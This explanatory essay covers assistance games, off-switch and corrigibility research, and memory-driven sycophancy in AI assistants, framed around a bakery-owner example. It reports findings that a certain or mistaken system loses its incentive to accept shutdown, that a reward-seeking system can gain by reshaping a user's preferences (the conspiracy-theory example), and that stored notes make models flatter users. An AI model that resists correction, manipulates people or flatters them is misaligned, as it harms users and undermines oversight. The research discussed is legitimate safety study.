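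The robot learns by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each goal by how likely the person's action would be under it. Suppose the agent thinks the bakery owner is equally likely to want growth or shorter hours. It expects her to reject evening opening 20 per cent of the time if she wants growth and 80 per cent of the time if she wants shorter hours. When she rejects it,

P(shorter hours) = (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

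The next day she asks what a bigger oven costs. If an owner who wants growth is four times as likely to ask that as one who doesn't, the agent is back at even odds on whether she wants growth.

The agent's conclusion depends on the 20 and the 80, which come from its model of how she behaves. If she said no only because her head baker can't work late, she would have rejected the plan whichever goal she had, and the agent should have learned nothing about her goal from the refusal.

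### Why the system accepts correction, and when it stops

Uncertainty about θ also gives a system a reason to let people stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that can act at once, drop its plan, or announce the plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the agent could book the owner a stall at a Sunday market. The stall is worth 30 to her if she wants growth and costs her 10 if she wants shorter hours. With growth at 20 per cent, the options are worth

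- booking it: 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 10 = −2
- dropping the idea: 0
- waiting for her decision: 0.2 × 30 = 6

Waiting is best because she would allow the booking only if it was good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the system thinks the plan could be good or bad for her. Watching her and asking questions are worthwhile for the same reason, since both give the system information before it commits her to anything.

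This reason to wait disappears once the system is certain. If the agent is sure she wants growth, booking and waiting are both worth 30. If it also believes that she makes the wrong choice one time in five, waiting is worth only 24, and it does better by going ahead without her. Going ahead is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that a self-driving car shouldn't show a toddler an off switch. But a system can be certain and mistaken. Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that errors in the system's model of the reward can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

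Later versions of the off-switch game have similar limits. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if people are imperfectly rational, a system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an AI that observes everything the person observes has no incentive to defer, even if neither sees the whole situation.

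In all these models, the system defers to the owner because it is uncertain what she wants, so it has less reason to ask her as it learns more. As with Horvitz's rule, a designer who wants her to keep the decision about her lease has to add that requirement separately.

A system can also misread the corrections it accepts. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) give an example in which a person and a robot take turns adding blocks. The person wants shape A, but the robot initially treats shape B as three times as likely. Her next block has to go at the side to build A, but could go at the side or on top to build B. If she puts it at the side, a robot that takes her moves literally treats that move as twice as likely under A, which raises its probability for A from 25 to 40 per cent. That is still less than half, so it adds the block that completes B.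 Whenever such a robot starts with a probability above two-thirds for B, it will complete B wherever she puts her block.

The robot can resolve this by assuming that she chooses her moves partly to inform it. If she had wanted B, she would have put the block on top, which fits only B, so a block at the side must mean she wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works in games where every goal has a move that can single it out. Critics worry that such a robot will misread people who aren't trying to signal anything. The reply is that the robot at least responds more to what people do. That benefit seems worth the risk with blocks, but a bakery owner who turns down a plan at the end of a long day may not be trying to signal anything.

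### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues tried one with more than 10^400, set in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, and the assistant helps by placing and breaking blocks. Each correct block action scores 1 and each wrong one scores −1, whether the person or the assistant takes it.

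A standard trial-and-error method, PPO, did badly. Most blocks that an uninformed assistant places are wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by planning ahead. AlphaZero knows the rules and the score, but an assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor which blocks are correct. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict both from everything the two players have done so far. It gives a probability for each type of block at each position in the finished house. The program then plans as follows:

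1. It picks a promising action and samples a likely action for the person.
2. It scores both actions against its current guess about the house.
3. It continues several moves ahead in the same way, then starts again with other actions.
4. It chooses among the actions that the search favoured, and updates its guess when the person next does something.

The assistant needed a simulated person to practise with. Simulated builders that only maximised the score were too good. One finished 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, compared with 42 per cent for real people. The team got closer to human behaviour by combining planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 building sessions. The table shows how different assistants did with this simulated builder on houses they had not seen in training.

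| Assistant | House completed | Block actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the builder's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Then trained to imitate an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The two rival assistants were trained in ways that copy the early stages of training a language model. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test the later stage, training on human approval, because a single action, such as a step to the left, is hard to rate. The results therefore don't show that assistance games work better than the method behind most current assistants.

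Sixteen people then each built a house four times, in varying order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. For helpfulness, they rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone, and they were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one case, it had built the walls too high, and when the person broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

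This is good evidence that a machine can infer a complicated goal from ordinary behaviour. But the participants could see the finished house on their screens as a transparent blueprint so, unlike the bakery owner with her second shop, they never had to work out what they wanted.

### Assistance games in words

Laidlaw and colleagues only sketch how their method might train language models, but two other teams have applied assistance games to models that talk with people. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that keeps several weighted guesses, written in plain words, about what the user wants. Before acting, it simulates the answers a user might give to a question, estimates how much they would improve its action, and subtracts a penalty for asking. The most useful question isn't always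 about whatever is most uncertain. For example, the agent may have no idea whether the bakery owner prefers rye or spelt, but her answer wouldn't change the loan application.

In simulated cooking tasks, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test where users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, a version of REVOIR built on a small model asked fewer questions and relied on the corrections, while the other methods asked more. Relying on corrections is sensible when the user can still fix a mistake, as with an unsent draft, but not for an email that accepts a lease.

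Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when they had more time to think. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models used the extra effort to compose a better answer rather than to check whether they had understood the request. Language models played all the users in these tests, and real people may answer less clearly or lose patience sooner.

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single fixed θ with a list of goals in plain words that can grow, shrink and change. A shopper might begin with "buy cake ingredients", refine this to a vanilla cake for 12, and later add "no dairy". The paper's system, GOOD, proposes goals from the conversation, removes unlikely ones and ranks the rest. In shopping, household robot and coding tasks, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that worked from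 the conversation alone or from a summary, at a somewhat higher cost. Language models did most of the scoring, though a small check with people produced similar rankings.

In a smaller test, ranking goals was evidently easier than thinking of them. GOOD compared candidate goals in pairs and found the right one every time it was among the 20 provided, but when the system had to come up with the candidates itself, it was right 33 per cent of the time, no better than a model that simply read the question. Still, a list in plain words lets the owner read it and add what is missing.

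### Learning from people who work alongside the agent

People also reveal what they want by changing the agent's work while the agent is still working. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, studied this with professional designers in Figma, a program where several people can edit the same page. Their first agent couldn't tell a designer's changes from its own and sometimes undid them. A second agent, CLEO, tracked who had changed what and revised its plan only when a designer's action conflicted with the plan or pointed in a new direction.

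Ten designers used CLEO for two tasks. Their sessions produced 214 turns, each covering the agent's work on one request. One turn could include several kinds of behaviour.

| What the designer did while CLEO worked | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Left it alone and did something else | 70.1% |
| Watched without stepping in | 68.7% |
| Worked on the design at the same time | 31.8% |
| Gave spoken guidance or a new task | 28.5% |
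| Stopped it | 8.9% |

Designers often found it easier to show what they meant by editing the design than to describe it, especially for details such as spacing. Son and colleagues think an agent could learn someone's way of working from such edits. In their reading, a small correction means "do this from now on", copying part of an unfinished design means the direction is right, and leaving the agent alone means it can carry on. They propose this for future designs and did not test it in CLEO.

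Their own interviews suggest that an agent can learn the wrong thing if it treats silence as approval. Some designers saw a problem but didn't correct it, because they had their own work to do and correcting the agent felt like a burden. Others were unsure what the agent could do and held back to find out.

Edits can be ambiguous too. If the bakery owner changes "We would be delighted" to "Thanks for this" in a letter to the landlord, she may dislike gushing letters, or she may want to seem less keen while they negotiate the rent. The agent can use her wording in this letter, but it should ask before writing to her flour supplier in the same style.

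### When there is no fixed goal to find

Designers who watched CLEO work also discovered preferences they had not considered. This fits poorly with the original assistance game, which assumes that θ exists before the work starts and stays the same throughout. People make mistakes, change their minds and discover what they want as they go.

Mistakes are the easiest of these to allow for. A system can assume that people usually choose what is best for them and make serious errors less often than minor ones. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to solve assistance games that doesn't require the person to be rational. AssistanceZero went further by learning from how people actually build. But the system still needs the right model of the errors. If an owner always overestimates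 demand after a busy Saturday, an agent that treats her mistakes as random may conclude that she values growth.

Changes of mind are harder, because the system has to choose which version of the person to serve. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore all that and order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow.

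The assistant may also change what the person wants. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first exposure, which scores −100. But it makes him a believer, so each later exposure scores +100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions at the time, three exposures score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and leaving him alone scores 0, so the system does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks over time have a similar incentive. An agent that scored itself on the bakery owner's reactions could likewise gain by making her keen on a second shop, if keen owners are easier to please.

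A system that scores everything by a person's original wishes may keep the person from outgrowing them. If someone already believed in conspiracies when the system learned their preferences, it would keep showing them conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences count. Each either permits influence that people would object to or is so cautious that the system may do nothing in many situations. People manage to help friends whose wishes change even though they have no theory of how to do it, so Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic.

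The evolving list of goals in Ma and colleagues' work most directly addresses the problem that people discover what they want as they go. It lets the owner realise halfway through the forecast that she wants "no more than two early mornings a week". But the agent's own suggestions affect which goals she discovers. The formal score in this version of the game is the number of current goals the system satisfies, so an agent could in principle raise it by steering her toward easy ones. An agent that maximised her empowerment wouldn't have to guess her goals, but it would still need another way to choose between two conflicting wishes.

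A workable test is whether she would approve of the influence both before and after it changed her mind. Seeing a week's timetable for two shops may well put her off the idea, but she would probably be glad to have seen it either way. If the agent told her every morning that stopping at one shop would be a failure, she might also change her mind, but she would approve of that influence only after she had come to believe it. The test doesn't settle Alice's case, because she objected in advance to what she now wants. Her assistant could remind her of what she asked for and let her choose again, though that favours what she wants now, while she is hungry.

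## What goes wrong when the system remembers the person

An assistant can remind someone of an earlier wish only if it has kept a record of it. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes how memory systems do this in three steps. Extraction turns a conversation into short notes, retrieval picks out notes for a new conversation, and formatting adds them to the text the model reads before it answers. These steps add a few lines about the person to that text but don't change the model itself.

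Suppose the bakery owner tells the agent in March, "My regulars would follow my sourdough anywhere." The agent replies that it has no figures on this and that most people buy bread close to home. The system saves only one line, "Her regulars are loyal and would travel for her sourdough." In May she asks for a leaflet, and the agent uses the note to write about the bread people love most. In June she asks how many regulars would cross town to a second shop. The agent now treats the note as a fact about her customers and gives a higher estimate, because the system didn't save the agent's doubts from March.

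Products differ in how they build these notes. According to the technology site Thurrott, ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 with details that users asked it to keep, and a year later it could draw on all their past chats. The latest version also updates a summary of each user in the background. Claude saves notes on separate topics during a conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, and uses the same notes for longer tasks its agent carries out in the cloud.

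Some systems keep only the user's side of a conversation. In 2025, the programmer Willison found that ChatGPT left its own replies out of the past chats it recalled. He was relieved, because a bad answer was less likely to carry over into the next chat. But this also leaves out any corrections in those replies.

### Evidence that memory increases agreement

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of real conversations on sycophancy. Thirty-eight US students took their everyday questions to a chatbot for two weeks, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten stories of personal conflict, each ending with some version of "Was I wrong?" The stories came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, so a reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the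 writer had done anything wrong.

Each model answered with no background, with a student's past conversations, and with a short profile that a model had written from those conversations. The last two columns show changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic with no background | With past conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
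| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. This may be partly because the profile came with a prompt to personalise the answer. Conversations with no personal details also raised the rate by 5 to 15 points for three models, so some of the increase may come from putting any long text before the question.

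Jain and colleagues distinguished this kind of agreement from perspective sycophancy, where a model explains a subject from the person's own point of view. Students rated how closely explanations of ten political topics matched their views. Past conversations made no significant difference on average, but the match was closer when the model had correctly inferred a student's politics. The bakery owner is less likely to notice if an agent explains a new business tax entirely as a shopkeeper would see it than if it tells her she was right to snap at her head baker.

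Bensal and colleagues used their MIST benchmark to test what happens when a system shortens a conversation into notes. They simulated conversations in which a user held a mistaken view and an assistant politely corrected it. A model then answered a related question after reading either the whole conversation or notes on it from one of three commercial systems. The table shows how often models switched to the user's wrong answer on moral questions they had got right without the conversation or notes.

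| Model | Whole conversation | Mem0 notes | MemOS notes | Zep notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

On science and medical questions, the rates were far lower, between 2.8 and 14.4 per cent with notes. This may be because models treat moral views as a personal matter, although the researchers chose moral questions on which most people agree.

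The notes seem to do harm mainly because of what they leave out. When the simulated assistant contradicted the user instead of agreeing, the rate with Mem0 fell only from 43.7 to 42.1 per cent. With Zep, which also keeps some of what the assistant said, it fell from 24.8 to 15.7 per cent. Presentation also matters, since calling the whole conversation "memories" raised the rate on moral questions from 12.6 to 21.4 per cent. Replacing the conversation with notes raised that rate to 31.2 per cent.

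Models rely heavily on stored beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true, so the same mechanism can also help. When the simulated user's view was right, notes from Mem0 and MemOS led the model to correct its answers to about 87 per cent of the moral questions it had first got wrong.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest failure rates. The researchers gave each of 18 models a question preceded by 4 to 16 notes about an invented user. In 200 cases, the notes included a belief that should not have affected the answer, and the median model failed on 97.8 per cent of these. In another 200, the notes came from an unrelated part of the user's life, and the median failure rate was 53 per cent. A failure here would be like the agent mentioning her father's illness in a letter to the landlord. GPT-5.2 did best, failing on 59 per cent of the first set and 4 per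 cent of the second.

This benchmark is more useful for comparing models and remedies than for estimating how often ordinary users get a biased answer. Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, and they counted a failure if any one of three answers was bad. A model that failed on 60 per cent of single answers would fail at least once in three tries about 94 per cent of the time, if the tries were independent. Memory is still part of the cause, because failures dropped substantially when the researchers removed the notes.

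### Why some experiments find little effect

One result in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) seems to contradict all this. Kelley and Riedl gave nine models difficult multiple-choice questions and told them that the user strongly believed a particular wrong answer. Sometimes they added a profile of the user's age, education, work and personality. On philosophy questions, eight of the nine models agreed with the wrong answer about as often with the profile as without it. On law questions, one model, Mistral Small 3.2, agreed less often with the profile (57.2 per cent, against 67.8 without it).

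With about 500 questions per subject, a test of a single model could easily miss a difference of five points. This was also a side test. Kelley and Riedl's main finding is that the effect depends on the model's role. As advisers, models with a profile used softer language but were more likely to challenge how people framed their problems. As debating partners, they became more open to the user's position. Over ten rounds of argument, a profile alone did not make a model change sides more often, but arguments drawn from the user's life did.

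A larger experiment from Meta helps explain the disagreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages, each meant to get the model to agree with a particular invented person. They counted agreement as a fault only where the claim called for correction or caution, since agreeing with a correct claim isn't sycophantic. Fourteen models answered each message after being given different kinds of background.

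| What the model read first | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A profile of the same person | +6.97 |
| A profile of someone else | Little change |
| A long personal conversation, with the same person or another | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A long text about maths, science and coding | −1.45 |
| A profile of the same person, then the long technical text | +2.42 |

A profile has the most effect when it matches the claim and comes directly before it. A personal conversation also has a small effect on its own, whoever the user is. With the matching profile, the effect ranged from +0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to +21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

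Kelley and Riedl chose profiles at random, so few would have been relevant to a philosophy question. In that respect they were like the profiles of someone else in the Meta experiment, which made little difference. The notes in MIST, by contrast, often stated the exact belief that the question tested. The user in the philosophy test also named the wrong answer whether or not there was a profile, so there was already pressure to agree. In MIST, that pressure came only from the conversation or the notes.

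The students' profiles had large effects even though they had little to do with the Reddit stories. The prompt to personalise may explain this, and so may the type of question, since "Was I wrong?" leaves a model more room to please the user than a multiple-choice question does. Both explanations fit the results, but none of the experiments varied all of these features together.

For the bakery, the risk is therefore greatest when a note is about the same thing as the question. Her remark about loyal regulars is unlikely to affect the system's answer about loan repayments, but it could easily affect its estimate of how many regulars would cross town.

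### Learning a preference or causing it

These studies all measure what the model says, but the person may change too, which is a deeper problem. Carroll and colleagues showed that a system rewarded for satisfying someone can earn more reward by changing what that person wants, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories. Memory adds another way for this to happen, because the system can save a preference it helped create.

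Suppose the agent is the first to suggest that the business should grow, and the tired owner replies, "I suppose so." The system saves the note "Wants to grow the business," without recording that the agent raised the idea. The next forecast opens with the case for expansion. She gets used to the idea and agrees again, which makes the note look better supported.

It is easy to lose track of who said what in a system's notes. When Bensal and colleagues relabelled the assistant's replies so that Mem0 would include them, the notes typically recorded the assistant's view as part of what the user believed. Mem0 doesn't normally run this way, but any system that summarises both sides of a conversation has to avoid the same mistake.

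An agent can also put too much weight on her agreement. Suppose she would say yes to its suggestions 80 per cent of the time if she wanted growth, and 60 per cent of the time if she didn't, because saying yes ends the conversation. Starting from even odds, three yeses should raise the probability that she wants growth to

0.8³ ÷ (0.8³ + 0.6³) = 0.70

If the agent wrongly assumes she would say yes only 20 per cent of the time when she didn't want growth, it puts the probability that she wants growth at more than 98 per cent.

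The system has learned a shop owner's preference if she would have wanted the same thing however it presented the options; otherwise, the presentation helped cause the preference. Nobody can observe how the same person would have responded to a different presentation, but a company can compare groups. It could show some owners the forecast for one shop first and others the forecast for two shops first, then ask them all a month later what they want. If the two groups' answers differed, the order would have helped create the preference.

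The evidence is weaker for a single owner. The system can record whether she or the agent raised an idea first, and keep her exact words. The agent can also ask what she would like her working week to look like in two years before it shows her any forecast, but her answer might still reflect months of earlier conversations.

It is unclear how strongly current training rewards this kind of influence. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human ratings and found that people favoured the more agreeable of two answers by only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and that this preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. This weakens the claim that raters teach models to flatter. Automated graders may add some pressure to flatter, because one grading guide for "social harmony" rewarded avoiding awkward corrections even when the user was wrong. But these tests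 covered single replies, and none of the studies followed people to see whether their wishes changed.

### Letting people see and correct the notes

The most obvious remedy is to show people what the system has stored. Claude lists its notes by topic, and users can edit or delete each one. ChatGPT has an editable summary, and its answers may be followed by a list of the chats, notes, files or emails that helped to personalise them. OpenAI warns that this list may be incomplete.

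Corrections can work well. In MIST, the rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1 to 6.9 per cent when the simulated user admitted the mistake during the conversation. If the bakery owner tells the agent, "I was only guessing about my regulars," the next note will probably include her doubt.

But she has to realise that something needs correcting. The note about her regulars accurately records what she said, and she believes it, so it won't look wrong when she reads the list. Showing people their notes therefore helps them catch mistakes in what the system recorded more than mistakes in what they believe. Reviewing the notes also takes time, and people who skim permission prompts may well skim their notes too.

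A list of notes can't show what a model infers from them either. In Kelley and Riedl's debates, models were more accommodating toward people whose profiles suggested they liked validation, although the researchers hadn't told the models how to use the profiles. Jain and colleagues suggest showing which remembered details shaped each answer and letting people turn personalisation down. The note about her regulars would then appear next to the estimate it affects, where she is more likely to question it.

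Memory also reduces privacy, both for the user and for other people, since Claude's memory can include details about people in the user's work and life. If the owner mentions that her head baker may leave, the system might save that, and the baker has no way to see or correct the note.

### Limiting what memory can affect

A system could instead ignore notes that don't seem relevant. Pulipaka and colleagues tried this by comparing the wording of each note with the question. The strictest filter cut sycophancy failures from 88 to 14 per cent, but mostly by discarding notes whether or not they were useful. The system failed to make proper use of helpful notes in 97 per cent of cases, up from 20.

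A gentler method, having a second model choose the notes, reduced leaks from unrelated parts of life from 50 to 31 per cent. It left sycophancy almost unchanged, probably because the belief that causes it is usually relevant to the question, as the owner's remark about her regulars is. Relevance is therefore the wrong filter, and the system has to limit how the model uses a note.

Instructions can help with this. The best-balanced prompt in *PersistBench* told models to separate relevant notes from irrelevant ones and never to treat the user's opinions as facts. A similar warning in MIST reduced wrong answers on moral questions from 41.0 to 26.5 per cent, though accuracy on a separate memory test slipped from 73.6 to 72.6 per cent. Replacing the notes with summaries of about the same length that kept both sides of the conversation did better on both, with 12.8 per cent wrong answers and 75.7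 per cent accuracy on the memory test. Bensal and colleagues don't recommend these summaries for products yet, because they had no way to update an old one when the person's situation changed.

For the second shop, the agent could estimate how many regulars would cross town without looking at its notes about her. It could then use the notes for decisions that are hers, such as refusing to borrow against her house. If it also made the estimate with the notes, a large gap between the two would show her how much her optimism had raised the figure. Estimating twice doubles the work for that step, so it makes sense only for a few important figures.

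She can also do this herself. ChatGPT's temporary chats can run without existing memories, and Claude's users can pause its memory, which stops it from using old notes or making new ones. But she then has to explain her situation again, and she may well repeat the remark about her regulars.

### Forgetting

Some notes should expire. OpenAI lists staying current among its aims for ChatGPT's memory and gives the example of a user planning a party for next Saturday, a note that is out of date the day after the party. A user's wish to grow her business has no such date, because it may last for years or end suddenly if her father falls ill.

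Deleting a memory by hand can take several steps. Telling ChatGPT "Don't mention this again" makes it bring a detail up less often but doesn't delete the original. To remove a saved memory fully, users have to delete both the memory and the chat it came from, then check their files and connected apps. In Claude, notes remain after users delete the conversation that produced them, so they have to delete the notes separately.

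Protecting privacy can also make the system's memory misleading. By default, Anthropic has Claude leave sensitive subjects such as health out of its memory. Claude might therefore save in January that the owner wants to grow, but not save in September that her father is ill. Its memory would then keep the note about growth without the reason to doubt it. She can allow sensitive topics, but then the system holds more private information about her family.

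Deleting every note after six months would remove her outdated wish to grow the business, but also her rule about the house. The agent might then base its plan on a mortgage she would never accept. It would do better to keep the date and her own words with each note, and to check old notes only when something important depends on them. It could send out the leaflet without checking, but before starting the forecast it could ask, "In January you said you wanted to grow the business. Is that still what you want?"
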